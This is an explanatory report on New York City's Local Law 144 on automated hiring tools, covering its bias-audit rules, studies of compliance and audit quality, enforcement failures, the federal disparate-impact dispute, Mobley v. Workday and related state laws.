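The text, in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
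- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

If an employer gives the software's score 30% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 35% each, its tool is exempt from the audit. If another employer rents the same product but gives the score 40% and the other two 30% each, it needs an audit.

The law also applies only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) points out that this exempts a formula whose weights a manager set by hand, even if the manager set them in order to discriminate, which would still violate Title VII. Only people who have applied for a particular job count as candidates, so a search through a database of registered jobseekers, like Barcelona's, would probably fall outside the law too.

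An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must have had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

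When a tool gives scores and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. That share may have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the women's ratio is 0.33.

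The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

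Local Law 144 sets no passing score for a bias audit. The city's rules illustrate the calculations with an invented tool that rates applicants for "culture fit", on which white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the disparity. But even if the disparity were certain, the law would let the employer keep using the tool as long as it published the figures.

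The law depends on people being able to find the audit reports. According to Groves and colleagues, it was meant to help jobseekers make better-informed choices and to lead employers and vendors to improve their tools to protect their reputations.

### Why a missing report proves little

In the months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as jobseekers and look for bias audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%).

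Outsiders cannot tell whether most of the other employers were breaking the law, according to Wright and colleagues, even though surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread. An employer with no visible report may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that the law does not apply because its managers influence hiring decisions more than its software does. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It may also have received a bad audit and illegally withheld it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which they can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that violate the law.

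Some employers stopped using the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Others can remain exempt from the law by giving human managers the predominant role, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. That exemption looks generous given the résumé-screening experiment, in which people made every choice themselves but largely followed biased recommendations. An employer whose recruiters behaved the same way could sincerely describe its software as one factor among several.

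Employers also have a financial reason to withhold poor audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and losing a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish. Employers with good figures therefore have the most reason to publish, which may be why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8.

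Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 about how the law worked in practice. They report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can explain why audit reports are scarce, but they cannot show how many employers each explanation applies to. Some auditors who had published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules.

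### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published by early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

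In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That seems to contradict the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. But a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, because it covers each combination of race and sex. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

The two findings are therefore compatible. One low ratio in a long table, perhaps for a group of a dozen people, is weak evidence that a tool is biased. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had less than four fifths of a white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

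Some auditors' methods are more troubling. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rules let auditors combine records from several employers and jobs, which can hide a disparity at any one employer or in any one job. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to draw on the same analyses.

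Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. Some auditors invented the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are on average the same for every group, whatever the tool does, so an audit based on them cannot detect bias.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm said a tool had failed.

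The researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using the audited tool. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

### How missing data can hide a disparity

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits left far more people out of the calculation than they included.

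Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a screening tool. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 25 of them passed. If all 100 are women, the true figures are:

- Women's selection rate: (45 + 25) ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.35
- Women's impact ratio: 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7

The published report would still give the ratio as 0.9.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much people with missing data could change each published ratio. They assumed that all of these people belonged to the group in question, and that either none or all of them passed. In the example, the women's selection rate could range from 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%, to 145 ÷ 200, or 72.5%, and the ratio from 0.45 to 1.45.

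By this method, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed how many people were missing could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the others, the share fell to 28%. On that assumption, 50 of the missing people in the example are women, and the lowest possible ratio is 45 ÷ 150 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. Both percentages are worst-case figures for how many ratios could fail the four-fifths rule, not estimates of how many do.

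Auditors could reduce this uncertainty with little extra work. The tool has made a decision about every applicant, so auditors can find out how many of those with missing data passed. The rules only require them to publish the number of these applicants. In the example, a reader who saw a pass rate of 25% among people who did not state their sex, compared with 47.5% among those who did, would know that the first group needs a closer look.

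### One violation or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that his staff had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

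All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison shows how poorly the city checked employers that had made some effort to comply. It does not cover employers that published nothing. No tribunal has ruled on the potential violations.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received few. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The comptroller's staff found that the city's 311 hotline was another reason for the low number of complaints, because 75% of their test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working hotline, applicants would struggle to complain, because they cannot see how much weight an employer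 gives to a score.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and get help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violators without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

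The last two refusals weaken the city's claim about the scale of the problem, because the department cannot learn how common violations are if it investigates only when someone complains. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

The department has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases against delivery apps and employment agencies, including a judgment imposing more than $2.2 million in penalties, but lists none under Local Law 144. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The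 Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more staff and a new data-analysis division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A published penalty under Local Law 144 would be more useful to employers than these warnings, because it would show how the department interprets the three tests for coverage.

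The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### What a bad ratio sets in motion

Local Law 144 sets no standard that an audit result could violate, so any consequence of a bad ratio has to come from discrimination law. The law states that it does not limit anyone's right to sue or the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. A rejected applicant could therefore cite a published ratio in court. It might not help her much, because she needs figures for the employer and job that turned her down, and the audit may combine data from several employers and jobs.

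Responsibility is also divided between regulators. Wright and colleagues observe that the city department requires figures on a matter the EEOC is responsible for, yet the EEOC would usually learn of those figures only through a discrimination complaint. The EEOC is now less likely to act on them.

### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department issued an opinion arguing that enforcing disparate-impact liability contradicts Title VII, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

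Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, which makes the claim surprising at first. But an employer that tries to even out its results may treat people differently because of race, which Title VII also forbids. The CFPB raised the same problem about lenders.

The Supreme Court considered this conflict in 2009 in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed, and that an employer may discard results for such a reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

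The statute's text gives defenders of disparate impact strong support. The 1991 amendment sets out how a claimant proves a disparate-impact case, and an executive department cannot repeal a statute. *Ricci* limited what employers may do to avoid liability but left the liability in place. The conflict is also narrower than *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, suggests. An employer takes nothing away from an identifiable person if it tests several screening tools before anyone applies and chooses an equally good one with a smaller disparity.

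Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, has warned that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people (Hendrix, 2026, *This Labor Day, Consider AI's Impact on Hiring*). If a tool does this more often to one racial group, applicants who must prove intent face the same difficulty as borrowers under the new credit rule.

The EEOC had begun to pull back before the opinion, telling its offices in September 2025 to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The agency's proposal to rescind the 1978 hiring guidelines would not change the New York audits, because the city's rules have their own definition of the impact ratio.

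Workers can still sue because Title VII itself gives them that right. A worker must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but she can go to court after the agency closes it, because closing it does not decide her case. She does lose a public investigator who could demand the employer's records at no cost to her, so she has to find a lawyer willing to pay for experts before anyone knows what the records contain.

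State claims survive because Title VII generally leaves states' own discrimination laws in force, except those that require something Title VII forbids. If courts accepted that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, employers could try to use this exception against state rules. The mortgage lenders challenging New Jersey's rule have made a similar argument about lending.

### Mobley v. Workday

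The most important private case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers using its hiring platform, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

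Workday argued that the law did not apply to it because its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California rejected that argument at an early stage. She held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other people aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period.

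These rulings decide who may bring which claims. They do not establish that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. In October 2026, Mills still listed the case, which now includes claims under state law, among those testing how far vendors can be liable.

The case could address gaps in Local Law 144. The law places duties on employers, although the vendor usually holds the model and the data. Its audits do not cover age, so a tool could have perfect published ratios and still reject most applicants over 50. The age claim rests on the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, not Title VII.

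A win for Mobley would give vendors a reason to test their products before selling them. It could also make vendors share less information, because their test results might become evidence against them.

According to Mills, another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether a company that scores applicants is producing consumer reports, rather than whether it discriminates. If so, the company would have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people a right to see and dispute what a reporting company holds about them. An applicant could then challenge an incorrect score without showing how the software treated anyone else.

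### What the states require

California, Illinois and Colorado have each connected automated hiring more directly to discrimination law than New York City did.

| Place | Main duties | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly audit, published ratios and notice to applicants | Nothing under Local Law 144 |
| California | No discriminatory use of automated systems; records kept for four years | The result, and the employer's response to it, can be evidence in a discrimination case |
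| Illinois | Notice; no AI with a discriminatory effect; no use of postal codes as a proxy for a protected trait | A complaint to the state's human rights department, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Colorado (2024 act, as passed) | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, yearly impact assessments, notice and a chance to appeal | A report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination |

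California's civil rights regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. They do not require an audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested its system, how well and how recently it did so, what it found and how it responded. If an employer finds a ratio of 0.6, its response therefore becomes evidence for or against it, depending on whether it fixed the problem. The absence of testing also counts, so an employer cannot avoid the issue by never testing. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described increasingly complex obligations for employers in the state.

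From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to tell applicants about automated hiring decisions and, with some exceptions, to let them opt out. The state legislature has also passed the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems for firing and discipline decisions. The governor had until September 30, 2026, to sign or veto it.

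The Illinois law took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike New York City's law, it forbids discriminatory effects, but it does not require audits or published figures. Applicants in Chicago therefore have a clearer right than those in New York but less information to help them enforce it.

Colorado's act was the broadest of the three, covering lending, housing and public services as well as jobs. Only the attorney general could enforce it. It has also had the most trouble getting started. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves another session to rewrite it. In December 2025 the president issued an order that criticised the act by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

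Bills in the New York State legislature would close the gap left by Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool. Fisher Phillips reports that the bills would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, so enforcement would no longer depend on one city department.

A presidential order cannot cancel a state statute, though Congress could. Epstein Becker Green reports that the discussion draft of the most comprehensive federal AI bill would override some state AI laws but leave states with authority over AI in employment.
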